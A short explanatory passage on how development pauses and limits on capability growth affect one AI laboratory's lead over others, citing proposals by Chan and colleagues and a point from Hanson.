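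Deliberate pauses can narrow the gap or preserve it, depending on who pauses. If only the leader stops for two months, a four-month lead becomes two months, and at two-week doublings its advantage falls from about 400-fold to 20-fold. If everyone stops, the lead is the same when they start again. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. A limit that kept every laboratory's doubling time at four months or more would keep the advantage from a four-month lead to at most twofold, but governments would need a way to check that laboratories complied. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except its favourite, which would help create the kind of leader that Hanson thought unlikely.
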